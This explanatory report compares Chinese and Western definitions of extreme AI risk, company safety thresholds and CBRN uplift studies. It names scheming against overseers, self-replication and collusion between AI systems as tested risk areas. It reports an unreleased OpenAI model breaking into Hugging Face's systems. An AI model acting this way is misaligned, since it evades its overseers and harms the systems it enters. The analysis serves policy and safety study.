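Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The cover of version 3.0 translates it as "Safety" in the English title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. An English-speaking engineer might use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for keeping out attackers. A Chinese official who says *anquan* can mean either of these, and also the stability of the state and of society.

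Version 1.0 warns that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security", and that hostile actors could use AI to wage "cognitive warfare" and interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also lists changes in people's views on employment, fertility and education as a risk, because these could unsettle the traditional social order.

Suppose someone uses AI to fabricate a video of a massacre, and large, peaceful crowds fill the streets of several cities for a week, with no injuries or property damage. This would fall far short of a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, though Europe's Code of Practice might cover it as harmful manipulation. A Chinese regulator could consider it one of the most serious AI incidents ever.

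*Anquan* is broad enough that some American policies also count as safety risks. TC260 warns in version 3.0 that "individual countries" (个别国家) use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. It doesn't name the countries, but the description fits American controls on advanced chips, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. An American official who proposes talks on "AI safety risks" may not expect to discuss export controls, but a Chinese official can cite version 3.0 as a reason to include them.

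In practice, Chinese regulators have prioritized political content. Sheehan and Singer call controlling it the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date, and they didn't expect version 2.0 to change that. A year later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found the authorities still focused mainly on information security and content, ahead of catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, so a regulator with limited attention has many risks besides those two to work on.

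### The Chinese case for a wide class

Chinese authors defend this breadth by arguing that security and development depend on each other. TC260 opens the principles of version 3.0 with a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security (共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观). It gives development and security equal weight and calls innovation the first priority. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from a state research institute, describes a "development flywheel" (发展飞轮) that needs a "safety core" (安全内核) inside it. On this view, a country that falls behind in AI is also insecure, so a safety rule that slows development also does some harm to security.

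A large, mostly Chinese group wrote the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax and one co-leader from the University of Cambridge. The report defines catastrophic and existential risks as widespread, hard to reverse and potentially threatening to humanity's long-term survival. Its main examples again combine, under one heading, AI systems that deceive people, copy themselves or escape control with "the proliferation of dangerous capabilities" to the wrong people.

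But the same authors rank crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing, because these have already done harm. They say nobody yet understands well what could set off a catastrophe. According to AI Safety in China, another state-affiliated think tank similarly gave loss of control of very advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

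The earlier planner reasoned the same way in putting the hospital's errors ahead of the rare attack. That approach is reasonable if the odds are right, but it is a poor guide if the odds of the rare event are changing quickly, and TC260 itself has become more worried about them. In the preface to version 3.0, its drafters say AI already shows signs of improving itself, and ask whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control. They also call for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险).

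China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of the risk for AI specifically. She doubts that he meant quite what Western researchers mean by it. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that broadened the idea of human control to include preserving human judgement and power.

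### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

Researchers have come closer than officials to a testable definition. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines give early warning that a model is approaching one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a developer whose model nears a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

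The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which argues that capability and safety should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees. The paper presents the yellow line as a complement to the responsible scaling policy of the American company Anthropic. So the Chinese scheme resembles American safety frameworks partly because its designers had read them.

The laboratory then tested models in seven areas:

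- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that does AI research without human control
- deception and scheming against the people in charge
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model had crossed a red line in any of the seven areas. None had crossed even a yellow line in cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, though some had in other areas.

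These results depend on what the tests can detect. One biological red line concerns a real-world effect, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", but the two benchmarks the framework prescribes for it, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, consist largely of biology exam questions. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not how much further an untrained person would get with its help. The testers similarly acknowledged that a fixed test can't capture what happens when a person works with an AI over a long period.

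The reassuring verdict is also out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reassessed five of the areas in February. In August, Concordia reported through AI Safety in China that its risk indices, which come from a separate monitoring platform, had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### What the companies have promised

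In late 2025, the best-known Chinese developers had not published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies and named frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then Zhipu) had made a looser joint pledge in December 2024, when they signed an industry group's AI safety commitments. Under a later version, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, signatories should assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", and prevent abuse in high-risk situations. This plausibly covers help with biological weapons. But it sets no threshold or test and names no one to judge compliance, so almost any company that evaluates its models could claim to have kept the promise. Liang Wenfeng, the chief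 executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have also spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to an article from Tsinghua CISS.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint text by Concordia AI and Z.ai from November 2026, adapts the Shanghai red and yellow lines to models that anyone can download. (Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework is unrelated to TC260's version 2.0.) The red lines now cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Developers can release a green-zone model in full. A yellow-zone model calls for a restricted or staged release, for instance to approved researchers first, and a red-zone model should stay unreleased until its developer has evaluated it again.

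Some of their advice is stricter than common practice. Developers should test a model with its safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them once the weights are public. They should also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because nobody can recall an open model.

Tse and colleagues recommend a more forgiving baseline, which compares a new open model with existing tools, including other companies' proprietary models. They see little added risk if the model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. California's lawmakers refused to let developers use such comparisons with other foundation models as an excuse. To guard against the "boiling frog" pattern, Tse and colleagues want developers to review from time to time whether small increases in risk have added up.

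Their threshold also depends on the society that receives the model. A model crosses it when the danger outpaces that society's ability to absorb the harm, for example through good cyber defences or checks on synthetic DNA orders. They want developers to reach a "holistic judgment" rather than apply a separate test to each factor. That is sensible as risk analysis, but it makes the threshold hard to share. Evaluators in a well-defended country and a poorly defended one could get identical scores for the same model but place it in different zones, and both could be right. Since the weights can be downloaded in either country, the better-defended one would in effect decide for the other.

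The one case to judge this approach by is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described it as close to American models at hacking. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws and presented the release as a help to defenders. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, report that the company first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. A competitor would still want to know what result would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights permanently.

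### From guidance to duty

China can turn guidance into rules quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time version 2.0 appeared. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expected China to move from guidance to rules much faster than the United States.

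China's rules on extreme AI risk have so far developed more slowly than its rules on labelling. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its translators at Georgetown University doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but AI Safety in China found that the revision places no new binding obligations on AI developers and doesn't directly address specific risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

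In May 2026, a TC260 working group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Legal experts have also drafted AI laws, but these are proposals, not government bills. The government introduced export controls on AI in the autumn. Before then, Arcesati thought it was unclear whether such controls would reflect worry about unsafe models or about losing know-how to foreigners.

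Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium, also writing for DigiChina, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. A company would then have, for the first time, a legal reason to care where China draws a red line. Chinese developers currently treat safety mostly as a matter of compliance, as Asia Society heard in Shanghai. The rules they must follow are mainly about content.

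## How do AI companies define it?

The big Western AI companies worry about much the same abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research with little human help. They disagree about how much harm counts as extreme. Some set the threshold at about 50 deaths, others at thousands, and several give no number. Each company judges its own models and can rewrite its own policy. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at its highest danger level for the first time, and released it two days later.

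### From fifty deaths to thousands

OpenAI uses two severity thresholds. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. That policy sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's law uses the same figures but also counts serious injuries.

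An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would therefore count as extreme under one OpenAI policy but not the other. The company warns that the older document "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". When it announced the newer policy, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The gap between the floors has no visible effect on the capability thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, the second of three tiers in the newer policy repeats the older policy's "High" threshold almost word for word, and the top tier repeats "Critical". If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the number of deaths, a floor at least forty times lower should have led to lower thresholds. The company probably chose the dangerous abilities first, and the floor serves mainly to keep less serious risks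 off the list.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Its 2026 policy covers the subject again as "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that signatories of Europe's Code of Practice must assess. OpenAI has not yet set out tiers for this risk, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

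The Preparedness Framework also limits OpenAI's closest tracking to dangers whose harm would be immediate or irreversible. A slow, reversible harm would not qualify, even if it eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

xAI changed its number within a few months. In August, xAI (2025) concentrated on requests that carried a real risk of killing over 100 people, or of causing damage above $1 billion, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. In a new framework dated 31 December, the day before California's law took effect, xAI (2025) included catastrophic risk as that law defines it, which brought the figure of 50 into its policy. The scope in its June framework is looser: xAI (2026) introduces it as a policy on "significant risks".

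Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk". Its first policy, in 2023, gave the example of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the same scale as OpenAI's. But in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended California's definition to legislators.

The other four companies describe extreme risks in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* both use the phrase "severe risks", and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses "severe, large-scale outcomes". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) focuses on national security and large-scale public safety. A reader can't tell from these descriptions whether 60 deaths would count. California's law partly addresses this by requiring the large developers it covers to explain how they manage risks above its threshold.

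| Policy | Severity floor | Main dangers | What follows at the higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
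| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | An example in the 2023 version: thousands of deaths | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Published risk reports; holding back depends partly on rivals |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | In words | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misaligned AI | Stronger security and safeguards at "Critical Capability Levels" |
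| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | In words | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Depends on how far a model would contribute to a catastrophe |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | In words | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Closer assessment and safeguards for highly capable models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | In words | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | No release above a "Critical Capability Threshold" without safeguards |
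| xAI, June 2026 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in August 2025; California's definition added that December | Malicious use, loss of control | Numerical limits on test results |

### What the policies have in common

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve company policies share a basic structure, including those of all seven companies covered here. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the shared parts, which include capability thresholds, protection of model weights against theft, safeguards on released models, and conditions for stopping. Most of these companies had promised to write such policies at a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR's comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, so it predates the large changes of 2026.

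The policies usually involve two decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which most of these companies belong, describes them in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A company first decides whether a model could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If so, it then decides whether the risk is acceptable enough to go ahead with training or release. Two companies could agree that a model is dangerous and still disagree about whether a filter on its answers makes it safe enough to sell.

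The companies' definitions are most alike on biological weapons. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes the published thresholds as slight variations on one test: whether the model significantly helps people with little scientific expertise obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

Companies can disagree about which available resources to compare a model with, because those resources change over time. OpenAI compares its models with the tools that existed in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. This fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases in risk from going unnoticed. A company that counts today's chatbots among the available resources could conclude that a model had not crossed the shared threshold, even if OpenAI concluded that it had.

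Companies also differ in how sure they need to be before treating a model as having crossed a threshold. OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes done so because it could not rule out a crossing. Another company might wait for positive evidence. The two could get identical scores on the same tests but label the model differently, so a rival that wants to compare labels has to know whether each company required evidence that the model had crossed the threshold or evidence that it had not.

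Some thresholds are partly secret. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Anthropic kept a list of specific CBRN abilities that would lead it to add stronger protections, but shared it only with selected bodies, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is sensible if the list would help an attacker, but competitors and governments that haven't seen the list cannot apply Anthropic's threshold to their own models.

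At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers factors such as the quality of the tests, so it isn't bound by the scores. This lets experts consider things a fixed test would miss, but an outsider with the same scores might reach a different verdict.

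### Abilities and consequences

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. A tester can set up a well-defended network and see whether the model gets in, without needing to know who might use the model or how many people they would hurt.

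According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Meta first defines a catastrophic outcome, then maps the chains of events that could lead to it and picks out the scenarios that might be enough to cause it. Meta's current threshold depends on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. Deciding that requires judging the attackers, the defences and the other available tools, as well as the model.

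Suppose a model can take over one type of industrial controller, but every power company has already replaced that type. A tester who looks only at abilities will record that the model succeeded. An analyst who starts from a nationwide blackout may find no way for the model to cause one, and so let it pass. Now suppose another model has only modest skills, but they supply the one thing missing from an otherwise complete attack. An ability test could miss this model, while the analyst might catch it if somebody had thought of the scenario.

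Meta's wording also affects how much a company can excuse itself by pointing to others. In 2025, Meta reserved its highest level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this excludes any model whose dangerous capability a competitor's model shares. The newer wording, about contributing substantially, seems harder to avoid because a model can do so even when others could do the same.

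Abilities are easier for rivals to compare, but even a precise ability threshold may be impossible to check from outside. For example, one way for AI to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, such as four weeks instead of twenty, and to keep up that pace for several months. A foreign government would need to see inside the company to know whether that had happened.

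xAI chose numbers that anyone could check. Under its August 2025 framework, it could release a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in a test. For loss of control, it used a test of honesty called MASK, on which the model had to lie less than half the time. Another company could apply both limits tomorrow and would probably get the same answers. But the limit on restricted requests measures how often a model refuses, not how much harm it could do if someone got past the refusals, and a model that lies 49 percent of the time passes the honesty test. An exact threshold can still be in the wrong place.

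### What happened when a model reached the top level

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards and security controls. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had separately broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

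In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. Much of the work on Astra remained paused until staff could move it to more secure systems, but the parts that already met the new standard could continue. The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

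On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. On 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release with stronger protections against harmful use, 27 days after OpenAI first thought the model might be Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads it. The halt was to last only until the company had specified the safeguards, and OpenAI can fairly say it did so in August. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, judged the model against it and decided when the new protections were good enough. In practice, Critical meant a delay and heavier security, so a rival government would have been wrong to take it to mean "never release".

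The levels themselves remain in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still assesses new models against High and Critical.

### Two years of moving lines

OpenAI's April 2025 revision had already removed the two lowest levels, Low and Medium, which the company said had played no practical part in its decisions. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the levels were useful anyway, because a full scale helps people think about how dangerous different models are.

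Fortune (2025) reported a bigger change: OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but would now release high-risk models with suitable precautions. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating for release already took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could qualify. Both versions depend on how good the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new standard for the High level very vague and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough.

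The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower-priority list. OpenAI's reasons were that the work needs classified information and that a would-be bomb-maker faces large physical obstacles, such as getting nuclear material. A company may therefore leave a danger off its main list because it can't study the danger properly, even if it thinks the harm would be just as severe. Governments that copy such a list should know why each item is there.

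Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, released in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" for some dangers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version an improvement overall, but finds the new section on governance thin and the whole policy still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

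Meta's 2025 policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, in a version that *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents as more rigorous. Several companies have moved closer on which dangers to cover, though they have kept changing the thresholds for each one.

Anthropic changed the most. In 2023 it promised to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped that structure. Anthropic now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. It also publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. The "AI Safety Levels" that organised the original policy are reduced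 to notes in an appendix. By July the policy had reached version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the science of testing was too immature. It doubted that a company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped.

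These are serious reasons, and outsiders may well learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old levels. But under the old policy a competitor could, at least in principle, know in advance what would make Anthropic stop. A competitor needs to know that rule beforehand if it wants to make its own restraint depend on Anthropic's, whereas a risk report explains a decision about a particular model.

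### If a rival does not hold back

Some policies let a company lower its safeguards in response to what other developers do. OpenAI's policy allows this if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then relax its own requirements if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and if it publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the other developer.

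OpenAI introduced the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), reasoning that its own safeguards achieve less once a similar, unprotected model is available, since an attacker can use that one instead. Anthropic's earlier policies had a similar provision in a footnote, and its current one has an appendix on competitors. In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic committed to delaying a highly dangerous model while it had a significant lead, but not once it had lost that lead. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

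The objection is that such clauses could produce the race to the bottom they are meant to avoid. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a rival released an equally dangerous model at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and that condition gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because once attackers have one badly protected model, a second adds less risk. A third company could then cite both models to justify weakening its own safeguards.

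A company that keeps a safeguard its rivals lack may lose customers and protect nobody. But a safeguard that lapses when a rival misbehaves is weakest when people need it most. The clauses suggest that these companies might accept stricter limits if they could be confident that their competitors had accepted them too, which is useful for negotiators to know.

### Outside grades

In December 2025 outside researchers graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is in charge. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

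Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers nobody has yet identified. All of them scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Their plans for handling loss of control were also weak, and typically described research they hoped to do.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. The scores also depend a good deal on the choice of criteria. Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on failures because they have long experience of aircraft failing, but AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes. Most of the seven companies have rewritten their policies since they were scored, so the individual scores are out of date.

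A more recent grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covered companies' safety as a whole. Three companies failed: DeepSeek in China, Mistral in Europe and xAI in the United States. xAI failed even though it had published some of the most exact thresholds.

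## When does AI help with a mass-casualty attack count as extreme?

Most definitions treat AI's help with a mass-casualty attack as extreme when it lets people with little training do something they could not have done otherwise. The main laws and company policies don't say how much more able the AI must make them, and researchers haven't agreed on a figure. In trials with mid-2025 AI models, novices who used AI answered biology questions much better at a computer, but they were no more likely to finish a long series of laboratory tasks. For cyberattacks, testers can measure the model's abilities directly. In December 2026, a British government institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-protected simulated network without human help.

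### Two measures of the same change

Uplift compares a person's chance of success with AI and without it. There are two simple ways to make the comparison:

- Difference = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)
- Ratio = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success without AI)

Suppose an AI model raises an untrained person's chance of carrying out an attack from 1 percent to 3 percent. A rule against raising anyone's chance by 10 percentage points or more would allow the model, because the increase is only 2 points. A rule against doubling anyone's chance would prohibit it, because the chance has tripled. The verdicts would be reversed for a model that raised a trained person's chance from 40 percent to 60 percent, because that is an increase of 20 points but only 1.5 times the original chance.

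The percentage-point difference in the chance of success is a better guide than the ratio to how many people may die. If 100 untrained people each make one attempt, and AI raises their chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, three attacks succeed on average instead of one. If each successful attack kills 1,000 people, that 2-point rise means 2,000 more deaths on average, so a threshold set in percentage points has to be low. The ratio can make tiny changes look huge. Going from one chance in a million to one in 100,000 is a tenfold increase, but all 100 attempts would still almost certainly fail.

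Both measures leave out the number of attempts. If twice as many people also tried because of AI, 200 attempts at 3 percent would give six successes on average instead of one. A trial can't detect an increase in attempts because the researchers decide how many people take part.

### Who gets the help, and with what

Policies differ on whom a model must be able to help for the risk to count as extreme. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help given to a "novice", meaning anyone with a "basic relevant technical background". Its Critical threshold includes help that lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy gave "undergraduate STEM degrees" (in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) as an example of a basic background.

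A team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights set a lower maximum level of expertise than Anthropic's old wording did. For the biological part of their study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) admitted only people who had completed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. This would exclude a new biology graduate, who would still count as having only a basic background under Anthropic's old wording.

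Whether a definition counts AI's help to experts as well as novices affects how much of the danger it covers. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 novices and 10 experts each want to carry out an attack. AI raises each novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent and each expert's from 30 to 50 percent. The expected number of successful attacks rises from one to three among the novices and from three to five among the experts. A definition that considers only novices would miss half of the increase.

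Definitions also differ on which stage of an attack AI must help with. An attack takes several steps, from obtaining materials to releasing the weapon, and failure at any of them ends it. Suppose there are five independent stages and an untrained person has a 40 percent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 1 percent (0.4⁵). If AI raises the chance at every stage to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to about 3 percent, the same threefold increase as before, from five modest improvements. A model that made one stage certain and gave no help with the others would raise the overall chance slightly less, to about 2.6 percent. If the person has no way of completing one stage, the overall chance stays at zero however much AI helps with the other four.

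Whether help counts as extreme can also depend on how reliable it is. A model might give one user in fifty a workable plan and mislead the rest. Gupta and colleagues read the main company policies as counting help only if it reliably leads to a working weapon, but they had to choose their own cut-offs to turn this into a test.

### Attack plans on paper

For that test, published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people without specialist knowledge. Each wrote a plan for an imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The attacks were meant to cause at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which involved acquiring and moving material. One group had only internet search, another had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third planned with internet search and then revised the plan with the model. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without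 knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

The model crossed the main threshold, which the team calls "material uplift", if it improved at least one score both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. The study's overall verdict of uplift also required meeting three further criteria: whether the model taught at an expert's level, whether it gave usable instructions, and how likely the plans were to work.

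| Kind of weapon | Rated as expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

Only the radiological results met all the criteria, but the model passed the team's 10 percent cut-off for expert-level instruction with all four kinds of weapon. California's law refers to "expert-level" help, whereas company policies mostly refer to a significant gain over other resources. An official who applied California's standard to these results would worry about all four kinds of weapon, while one who applied the companies' standard would worry only about radiological weapons.

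The rule about a tenth of the scale sets its threshold in points, so it can exclude a large relative increase from a low score. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, a rise from 1 to 3 percent triples the score but is too small to count. Gupta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also scoring each stage separately. In the five-stage example, the rise from 40 to 50 percent at a single stage would be just large enough to count. A company that scored only the attack as a whole would miss it.

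The percentages in the table reflect experts' opinions about whether a plan would work, since nobody carried out any of the plans. The team brought in an extra grader when two experts disagreed widely, but an expert may still overlook a practical difficulty that would stop a beginner. After the study, the developers trained the model to resist the relevant requests and updated its content filters. When they repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

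### At the computer and in the laboratory

Two other studies gave novices models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and reached very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent for those with the internet alone and over 17 percent for those who also had AI, a difference of about 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance itself. Negotiators who put "fourfold" into a threshold would need to specify whether they meant accuracy or the odds of a correct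 answer.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models alone often beat both groups. About 90 percent of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The study has some weaknesses as a trial. Ten participants took turns working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, and only the other 47 were assigned at random. AI brought no benefit on one of the eight problem sets. The researchers had given everyone working on that set the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed AI's advantage. If they are right, a model may offer large uplift to someone who has to find the right paper but none to someone who already has it.

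*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

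Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people who had the internet but no AI (6.6 percent). The observed uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.79. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The planners had expected success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

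Hong and colleagues found signs that AI helped modestly. On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them. People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that text can't.

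The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. But it may understate the danger, because many participants used the models clumsily and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

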